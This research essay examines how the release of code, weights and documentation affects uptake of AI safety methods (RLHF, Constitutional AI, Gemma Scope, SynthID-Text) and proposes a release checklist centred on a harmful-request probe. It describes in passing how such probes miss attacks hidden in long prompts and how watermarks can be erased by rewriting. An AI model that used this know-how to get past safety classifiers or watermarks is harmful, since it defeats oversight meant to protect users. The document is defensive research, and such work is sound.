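Half of the 24 benchmarks with code worked as released. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine. Scripts that ran took about two hours on average, including debugging, and only 16% of the benchmarks had a flawless installation guide. The team didn't run the code of the other 382 papers, so the study doesn't measure how often the code for safety methods works.

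Repairs can also make test results hard to compare. When OpenAI changed the commands in its Python library, old code stopped working with the new version. Six of the 27 benchmark repositories had problems of this kind. One tester rewrote the calls to OpenAI's models, while the other added code that translated the old commands. Two laboratories that repair the same benchmark differently may run slightly different tests, although Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the scores changed.

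### Citations to the benchmarks

Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). So did benchmarks whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005), but benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not differ significantly from those with no accessible code.

The comparison group in these tests contained only about seven papers, none of which had code. When the team compared code that ran immediately with code that needed repairs, it found no significant difference in citations. The results therefore support releasing code that people can get running, but provide little evidence about whether making it run the first time attracts more citations.

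Scores for code style and maintainability had no significant correlation with citations either. But with at most 27 repositories, a correlation weaker than about 0.38 would usually not be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. Good style could have a modest benefit that this sample is too small to detect.

The authors' prominence had a much clearer link with citations. The correlation between citations per day and the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors was 0.71. The team didn't control for prominence when it compared benchmarks with and without runnable code, so prominence could explain part of the difference between them. Prominent authors' code was no better by the style measures, but the team didn't report whether it was more likely to run.

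### Learning from human preferences

Case histories cover a longer period than citation studies usually do, and they show what outsiders had to do to use a method. One of the longest begins with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to train an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, without writing a formula for good behavior.

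In this method, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learns from these choices to score behavior. If its total scores for the clips are R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A clip that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The agent trains to earn high scores, and a person compares more clips as the agent's behavior changes. Making 5,000 comparisons takes about five hours and would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

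OpenAI announced the method in *Learning from human preferences* in June 2017. In August, it released RL-Teacher, an open implementation with a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page for collecting people's choices. The code was under 1,000 lines, not counting the agents.

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes Matthew Rahtz's side project to rebuild the method, which took eight months instead of the three he had expected and cost about $850 in computing. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version. A mistake in how the program scaled its rewards and images delayed him by a couple of months, because the reward predictor's accuracy looked fine throughout. Later, he found that settings he thought worked succeeded in only one run out of three.

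Rahtz's experience shows how much work it can take to rebuild a method, even one with few lines of code. It doesn't show that people who only wanted to use the method had to rebuild it, because he chose the project to improve his skills.

A library with broader support came five years after the paper. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) describes a package that includes learning from preferences and six related algorithms, with documentation, examples and automated tests that cover 98% of the code. Toloka, a data-labeling company, used the package in a tutorial on training an agent from human judgments. Toloka sells such judgments, so it had a commercial reason to make the method easy to try.

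### Human feedback for language models

The same idea spread much further once OpenAI applied it to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers instead of video clips, and a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers. OpenAI released code for an early version in 2019. In 2022 it used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better. The InstructGPT repository has a model card, sample outputs and instructions for the people who compared answers, but no training code.

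Others rebuilt the method anyway. By January 2023, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* was explaining how to recreate OpenAI's earlier work on summaries with trlX, an open library. It notes that RLHF had become popular after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had shown a very large audience what a model trained this way could do, which probably raised the expected benefit enough to justify a lot of rebuilding.

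*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives three reasons why outsiders still struggled to reproduce OpenAI's process: small details of the code can make training unstable, it is hard to judge whether a model follows instructions well, and each training run takes a long time. A programmer may therefore wait a long time to learn that a run went badly, and then have little idea why.

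OpenAI's older code helped with the first of these problems, although it had become hard to use. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a Hugging Face team reported that it could run the code only on one type of rented machine with eight older Nvidia chips. Part of OpenAI's data had also disappeared or become corrupted, so the team substituted similar data. It then wrote a new version of the code and checked it against the original. The two programs' results matched very closely throughout training.

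The older code also contained details that a reader could get wrong from the text. For example, OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries omits a square root in the formula for the reward model's starting weights. The paper gives their standard deviation as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the network, while the code uses 1/√(d + 1). At a width of 1,280, following the paper would make the starting weights about 36 times too small.

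RLHF is only a partial example of a method that spread without code. OpenAI published InstructGPT without its training code, but outsiders could study official code for two earlier versions of the method. A safety method with no such predecessor would be harder to rebuild.

### Constitutional AI on smaller models

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022 to replace much of the human feedback in training with feedback from a model. A model criticizes its own answers according to written principles and revises them. A model also judges which of two answers is better, and those judgments guide further training. Anthropic published the paper without training code or the weights of its model, which had about 52 billion parameters, so outsiders have mostly tried the method on much smaller models.

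Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, recreated the process with the open model Llama 3-8B. The success rate of attacks on the model fell by 40.8%, but so did its helpfulness score, by 9.8%. The final model also showed signs of collapse, in which a model gets worse from training on its own output. Zhang suggests that small models may not write answers good enough to learn from.

Model size may not be the only cause. Zhang's final stage used direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train on comparisons than the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's version. The rebuilt program may also contain an error. Running official code on the same small model would have helped separate these explanations.

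The results also depend on which small model people use. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested the self-criticism step on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Self-criticism made the Llama-based models' answers much less harmful but helped the other models less.

### Sparse autoencoders and released weights

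Weights matter more for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for understandable concepts inside a model. At each step, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one, c, in which most entries are zero, then tries to rebuild the original. A simple version is

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Dc + a

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M, b, D and a to make x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of c above zero. Ideally, each of those entries corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as text about a particular city.

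A sparse autoencoder takes little work to program, but a full set for a large model requires a separate one for each layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training such a set limited research outside industry. Their team at Google DeepMind therefore released trained autoencoders for every layer of two open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third, with a tutorial and an interactive demonstration.

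Other researchers have used the Gemma Scope autoencoders in published work. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained its own autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, but used two from Gemma Scope for the larger Gemma 2 2B. One has 16,384 features, of which about 43 are active at a time. When this autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the model's internal numbers, the model kept about 98% of the predictive ability it would have lost if those numbers had been set to zero.

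Demand for trained autoencoders like Gemma Scope's has lasted long enough for other groups to release similar sets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders from Gemma Scope, its successor, and equivalent projects for the Llama and Qwen models. A team that had to train all of these itself would need far more computing power.

Even good weights can be incompletely documented. Qwen Scope leaves out unusually large internal values, but its documentation doesn't specify the exact cutoff. A researcher who guesses the wrong cutoff may get different error measurements for the same autoencoder.

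These releases also become outdated in a way that general methods don't, because an autoencoder works with the model and layer it was trained on, and a new language model needs a new set. Google released a new set, Gemma Scope 2, for its next generation of models, and according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Releasing an autoencoder for a closed model would be of little use, because outsiders couldn't get the model's internal activations to put into it.

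### SynthID-Text and its release in a standard library

Of these methods, SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-generated text, has the most complete release. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates. SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the list and gives each a number that depends on a secret key and the preceding words. It then compares the candidates in pairs, over several rounds, and keeps the one with the higher number from each pair.

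The simplest version has two draws, one round, and numbers that are either 0 or 1. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, and the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0. "Big" wins unless both draws are "large", so it has a 75% chance. The numbers are just as likely to be reversed elsewhere in the text, so neither word becomes more common overall. But the winning words' numbers average 0.625, compared with 0.5 in ordinary text. Over 100 such choices, this excess is 2.5 times the random error in the average, which a detector with the key can usually detect, but over ten choices it is only 0.8 times the error. Where only one word is acceptable, the method leaves no detectable signal.

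Google DeepMind (2024) said in May that it would release the code for SynthID Text that summer. In October, Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced that the method was available in the Transformers library. Users choose a list of secret numbers and one other setting, then pass both to the function that generates text. Google DeepMind's own repository is for research, and its README directs people who want to build products to the Transformers version.

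Packaging made the watermark much easier to add than to detect. Users have to train a detector for their own key, and Hugging Face recommends training it on at least 10,000 example texts. They also have to keep the key secret, because anyone who learns it could copy the watermark.

The public code let outsiders test claims about the method. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the code on two open models. The watermark changed the quality of ordinary prose no more than a different random seed did. It had no measurable effect on the correctness of code from Gemma-2-9B, but the share of programs from Llama-3.1-8B that passed their tests fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

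Detection was less impressive. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages that were 200 tokens long and 56% to 59% of those that were 400 tokens long. It did little better than chance on computer code. The detector was a simple one that averages the numbers, so a trained detector might do better.

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of it in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models use it to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the commitment to mark content applies to models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026.

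Anthropic's adoption of the text-marking method is strong evidence of uptake, but only weak evidence that packaging was the reason. The code had been public for almost two years when the law requiring marking took effect, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it used that code or wrote its own version from the paper. In explaining its choice, Anthropic cites Google's test on live Gemini traffic, in which users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Since Anthropic had to mark its text anyway, evidence that the method wouldn't annoy customers may have mattered more than a convenient library.

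### Comparing the case histories

| Method | What its developers released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Paper, then a small implementation two months later | Rebuilt it within a year and packaged it by 2022 |
| RLHF in InstructGPT | Paper, model card and samples, with code only for earlier versions | Built open versions after ChatGPT made the method popular |
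| Constitutional AI | Paper without training code or weights | Recreated it on small models, with mixed results |
| Gemma Scope | Weights, tutorial and demonstration | Used the weights in new research |
| SynthID-Text | Paper, reference code and support in Transformers | Tested it independently; Anthropic deployed a version |

In these cases, the form of the release seems to have affected who used a method more than whether anyone used it. RLHF and Constitutional AI attracted attention without complete code, but outsiders had to spend time reconstructing them and couldn't always tell whether a disappointing result came from the method or from their reconstruction. With Gemma Scope and SynthID-Text, outsiders could immediately study how well the released tools worked.

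These are all well-known methods from large AI companies. Few people would have written about a safety method that failed for lack of code, or about a well-packaged one that nobody wanted, so both would be hard to find. The cases can show how a release helped or hindered people, but not how much code changes the chance of uptake for a typical safety method.

### Who needs a packaged safety method

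The few companies that train the most capable AI models could put a safety method into products that reach hundreds of millions of people. They employ many engineers who can rebuild a method from a paper. If only these companies' decisions matter, preparing usable, documented code may be largely a waste of a safety researcher's time.

The model of the engineer's decision shows when that would be true. In this invented example, implementing a method takes 80 days of work from the paper alone or 30 with official code, which also raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. A working version is worth 1,000 days to a frontier developer and 60 to a university group.

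| | Expected benefit and work from the paper | Expected benefit and work with code |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 400 days for 80 | 700 days for 30 |
| University group | 24 days for 80 | 42 days for 30 |

The developer should try the method in either case, while the university group should try it only if code is available. But even a rich company can't try everything. If it has 80 engineer-days and several methods to choose from, it could test two methods with code or one without. Code could therefore still affect which safety methods a frontier developer tries first.

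Such a company may save less than in the example. Its training programs are private and probably very different from a researcher's, so its engineers may have to rewrite even good code. They could still use the original to check their own version, as Hugging Face's team did with OpenAI's code.

Most other organizations are closer to the university group. They include smaller companies that adapt open models, academics who look for flaws in safety methods, and auditors who check developers' claims. They may not work on a method at all if its implementation or weights are missing. Frontier developers benefit from this work too, since an outsider may find a fault in a method before the developer deploys it.

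Even when a method's code is public, outsiders may be unable to verify how well a company's own version works. Nemecek and colleagues could test SynthID-Text on open models but not the version in Claude or Gemini, because neither model's developer has disclosed its exact settings or released matching text with and without the watermark.

### Withholding code to limit misuse

Some safety research produces material that could help an attacker, so researchers have a reason not to release everything. A jailbreak benchmark may contain prompts that work against real models and the harmful answers those prompts produced. Among Chu's benchmarks, 9 of the 12 on jailbreaks (75%) had a public repository, compared with 18 of the other 19 (95%). Concern about misuse could explain the gap, but with so few benchmarks it could easily be chance.

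Many authors who do release such material take few precautions. Only 6% of the benchmarks had ethical guidance in their repositories, although most of the papers discussed ethics. The files for JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, included 1,803 responses from attempted jailbreaks, 940 of them labelled successful. The successful responses included phishing instructions and defamatory articles. Anyone could download the files as plain text without seeing a warning or requesting access.

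A warning would help a student who opens the wrong file, but it wouldn't stop somebody who wants phishing instructions. Restricting access to the harmful answers would do more to prevent misuse, and authors can do that and still release the code that runs the test. Chu and colleagues counted a benchmark's data as available if its main scripts worked with the part the authors had released, so a partial release can be enough to run a benchmark.

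Withholding code protects people only if the code is hard to rebuild. A capable attacker can work from a detailed paper, as a frontier developer can, but a small company that wants the method for defense may give up. As AI agents make rebuilding easier, withholding code will stop fewer attackers. The argument for secrecy is stronger for what readers can't recreate from the paper, such as a list of attacks that still work or a model trained to cause harm.

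Some methods can be public because their security depends on a small secret. Google published how its SynthID-Text watermark works, but each user of the method chooses a private key, so publishing the program doesn't reveal the keys that Google and Anthropic use. A complete rewrite or a translation of the text can still weaken or erase the watermark.

A developer may also hold back a safety method because of problems other than misuse that better packaging would not solve. For example, Nemecek and colleagues report that OpenAI built a text watermark but decided against releasing it, in part because people could easily get around it. OpenAI was also concerned that even a low error rate would lead to many false accusations, and that detection would most hurt people who use AI to write in a second language.

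## The least a safety method needs for practitioners to apply it

The evidence supports including seven items when releasing a safety method. Preparing them would take about two and a half working days if the code already runs. This section uses a classifier that flags harmful requests to a chatbot to illustrate what each item does for a user.

As a language model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained simple classifiers on these numbers. Such a classifier, called a linear probe, calculates a score

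s = w · z + b

Here z is the list of rescaled activations, w holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe flags a request if s is above a threshold. Running it adds little compute because the language model computes the activations anyway.

Suppose a university group has published a probe for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and a small company wants to use the probe to protect its chatbot.

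### The seven items

| Item | Obstacle it removes | Evidence | Rough cost to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| License files for code and weights | The company can't tell what it may use | Company policies; a study of projects that changed their license | Half an hour, or more if the data or base model has its own terms |
| Exact versions of the software and base model | The code doesn't install or run | Attempts to run released code | 1 hour |
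| One command that runs a small example | Users can't tell whether their installation works | Citation comparisons; a small experiment on usage examples | Half a day |
| Weights, if training is costly | Users have to train the model again | Correlation with GitHub stars; the reuse of Gemma Scope | 1 to 2 hours |
| A function that fits an existing library | Users have to write code to connect the method to their system | Interviews; downloads of repackaged models | 1 day |
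| Expected output for a few inputs | Mistakes go unnoticed | Judgment alone | 1 hour |
| A statement of where the method fails | Users apply it where it doesn't work | Judgment alone | Half a day, if the authors have already run the tests |

The time estimates are guesses, and they add up to about an eighth of the four weeks the student in the earlier example would have spent on packaging.

The evidence for the first five items is mostly indirect. The closest thing to an experiment on uptake is the test of new model cards on Hugging Face, which had mixed results. For the last two items, people have documented the problem but nobody has tested the remedy. Matthew Rahtz, for example, lost a couple of months to a scaling mistake that he might have found by comparing against a few known outputs.

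Some items take little effort to release for a probe. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and one constant, and rescaling needs two more numbers for each weight. All 12,289 numbers fit in a file of about 50 kilobytes, so the group should release them even though training a probe takes little compute. The group can license its own code and weights but not Llama, so the README should also link to Meta's terms.

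### What a paper about the probe might leave out

If a paper reported only that its authors trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on Llama's activations, a company's engineer would have to guess at least four settings.

| Setting | Tsatsos's choice for Llama-3.1-8B | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Layer 17, counting from 0 | Reading entry 17 of the list that Transformers returns, when layer 17 is entry 18 |
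| Tokens | The average over the last 8 tokens of the plain request | Adding the chat format, so that some of the last 8 tokens are formatting markers |
| Scaling | Subtract the average of the training requests and divide by their standard deviation | Using the raw activations, or averages from other data |
| Threshold | 0 | Assuming that 0 suits the company's own traffic |

The program would still run after any of these mistakes. Suppose, for example, that someone forgets to rescale an activation with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the training data. With rescaling, a value of 60 becomes 1, so a weight of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the score. Without it, the same value adds 18, which could outweigh everything else in the score.

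Repeating the authors' search for the best layer may not lead to the layer they chose. Tsatsos's search picked layers ranging from 12 to 23 for this model, depending on which requests were in the training data. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, excluded the first quarter of the layers because an unrestricted search for one model usually chose the layer that represents individual tokens before the model has processed them in context. A reader would also need to know about this exclusion to repeat the search.

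Whether a probe works can depend on which tokens it uses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole request missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those inside very long prompts, where harmless text diluted the signal. A more complex probe, which used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of those in very long prompts.

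Tsatsos's paper gives all four settings, and the code is public. But the installation script didn't specify a version of Transformers, which would have taken one line, so the version that produced the results is uncertain.

### Why the threshold needs documentation

Suppose the company's chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the probe detects 90% of the harmful ones. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, the company gets 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. If it flags 0.1% of the harmless requests instead, the company gets the same 90 correct flags and about 100 false ones.

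Testing the probe on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests would hide this problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would produce 90 correct flags and about one false one. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually lowers detection too, so papers should report the detection and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.

Tsatsos used the logistic regression's default threshold of 0, where the predicted probability of harm is 50%, and didn't validate it on any data. At this threshold, the probes for four models flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They caught 59% to 81% of the harmful requests in the same test.

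Choosing a threshold on one dataset and using it on another didn't work either. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest, the dataset used for training. That threshold caught only 19% to 34% of those in a different benchmark.

The threshold can also become unsuitable when the model changes. Tsatsos applied the same probes to models that DeepSeek had made by training the originals further. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before, but at the default threshold they now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A release should therefore name the exact model, and users should recalibrate the threshold when they switch models.

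The number of harmless examples behind a threshold matters too. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, the team aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% but had only 40 to 47 harmless examples each time. The threshold was effectively the score of the highest-scoring one. If n is the number of examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds p is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 47 examples, there is a 5% chance that the true false-flag rate is above 6.2%, which would mean more than 6,000 false flags in the company's 100,000 requests. Being 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless examples from similar traffic.

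Companies that use probes consider ordinary traffic when they choose thresholds. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds of several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Because WildChat is public, a university group could set thresholds the same way and release the script, which a company could then run on its own traffic.

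### What can wait

Authors can leave code style until later. Chu and colleagues found no link between style scores and citations, although their sample was small. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models, no longer enforces its earlier code-quality standards, according to its *Technical Contribution Guide*. Authors can usually put off commenting every function too.

A complete API reference, a full set of automated tests and a place in a standard library are useful, but they take much longer to produce than the seven items. Authors can add them once people are using the method. AI agents can also tidy code later, but they can't recover a threshold or a layer number that nobody recorded.

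A contact address is worth adding immediately. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) point out in *BetterBench* that naming a contact person takes little time. Questions from the first users would also show the authors which instructions are unclear.

### Existing requirements

Four existing lists overlap with these seven items. Three are for evaluations (tests of AI models), and the fourth, from the software journal JOSS, is for research software in general.

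| Item | Inspect Evals | Reuel and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | JOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Yes, with the full text |
| Exact versions | Yes, for the repository and outside files | List of required software | Yes | List of required software |
| Small example | Standard command | Quick-start guide or demo | Yes | Usage examples |
| Weights | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
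| Fits an existing library | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Expected output | Space for results | Script that repeats the published results | Not listed | Tests or a sample input |
| Where it fails | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Inspect Evals has reduced what practitioners need to run a test. *Announcing Inspect Evals* (Allaire), from the UK AI Security Institute, presented the project as a way to stop organizations from each writing their own version of the same tests. Users could install one package and run a complicated test with a single command. The project's *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors of new tests to supply a report on whether the test measured what it claimed to and an analysis of how models behaved during it.

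As the collection grew to more than 120 evaluations, some of the aims began to conflict. Fixing exact software versions kept results stable, but different evaluations needed versions that couldn't be installed together. Thorough checks improved quality but discouraged contributors. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists an evaluation if it meets four simple requirements.

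The same conflict could affect the probe, since the company has to install it alongside its other software. The group could publish the exact versions it used for its results and, separately, a wider range it has tested.

*BetterBench* has the longest list of criteria, with 46 (40 in the conference version). Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks and found that 17 had no easy script for repeating the published results. But MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest overall score, so a benchmark can become popular without meeting many of the criteria. The criteria also carry equal weight, so an author with only two days can't tell from the list where to start.

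The checklist from Chu and colleagues is closer to a minimum. Its items are exact versions, a small example that runs, installation and data instructions, warnings about harmful content, and occasional checks that the code still works. A survey of 42 safety researchers supports including the example, since most of them expected at least that. However, people who answer such a survey may care more about code than others do.

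In its *Review criteria*, JOSS asks for far more than a minimum, including at least six months of public development and evidence that other people have contributed to or used the software. A new safety method can't meet those conditions on the day its paper appears. JOSS is also stricter than the other lists about licenses, and doesn't accept a README that only says "MIT license" without a file containing the license text.

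None of the four lists asks for weights or a threshold, because their authors didn't have runtime checks like the probe in mind.

### Training procedures, evaluations and runtime checks

The seven items need adjusting slightly for each kind of safety method. For a training procedure, users need the training code and every setting. The small example should be a training run on a small model that finishes in about an hour. Its expected output should include the scores recorded during training, because a run can fail without an error message. Authors should also state how many runs they tried and how many succeeded.

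Safety training can make a model less useful, so a paper on a safety method should report the model's general ability before and after training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) averages scores on three tests, of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, relative to the original model. Separate scores would be more useful to a company, because an average of 97% could mean a small loss on every test, or no loss on two and a fall to 91% on the third, which might be the one that matters to its customers.

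An evaluation usually has no weights to release. Its users need the test questions, the exact prompts, the scoring code and a result for at least one named model. The *Technical Contribution Guide* asks for a published result on a leading model so that reviewers can check whether a new implementation gives similar scores. Authors should also run the test several times, because users otherwise can't tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance. In the *BetterBench* sample, 14 of the 24 benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. If the authors restrict access to dangerous material, the small example can use a harmless sample.

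For a runtime check such as a probe, practitioners need the threshold for flagging a request and the rates of false alarms and missed detections. The paper should also report how much time the check adds to each request and what users should do with a flag. A company that blocks every flagged request needs a very low false-alarm rate, but one that sends flagged requests for a second check can tolerate more false alarms.

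Anthropic uses a second check of this kind. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a more powerful classifier. In one month of use, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. In the company's example, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would send 1,089 of the 100,000 requests to the second check, so even an expensive classifier could be affordable.

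### Whether easy defaults invite careless use

If a probe works with one line of code, a company may install it untested and assume its chatbot is safe. This concern is reasonable because practitioners who tried fairness toolkits copied examples that didn't suit their product, and Tsatsos's results show how badly a default threshold can fit new requests.

Leaving out the recommended threshold wouldn't prevent careless use. The standard scikit-learn function for logistic regression uses a threshold of 0, so a user who finds no advice will probably use that. Making the method hard to use would deter some careless users, but it would also deter small companies that would have tested it properly.

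A better design would make the example easy to run but require one more step before real use. The group's function could return only a score until the company supplies a file of its own harmless requests and a maximum false-alarm rate. It would then calculate the threshold, or return an error if the file contained too few requests to support that rate. The company would need perhaps 3,000 requests. A chatbot already in use can receive that many quickly, but someone would have to check that they are harmless.

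This step limits false alarms but doesn't show how many attacks the probe misses. To estimate that, the company needs harmful examples, which are harder to collect, and the paper's account of where the method fails. That account should also compare the probe with a simpler alternative. On the benchmark that Tsatsos hadn't used for training, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 67% of the time, while a classifier that used only the text did so 64% of the time. A company that saw those figures might reasonably choose the text classifier, which needs no access to the model's activations.
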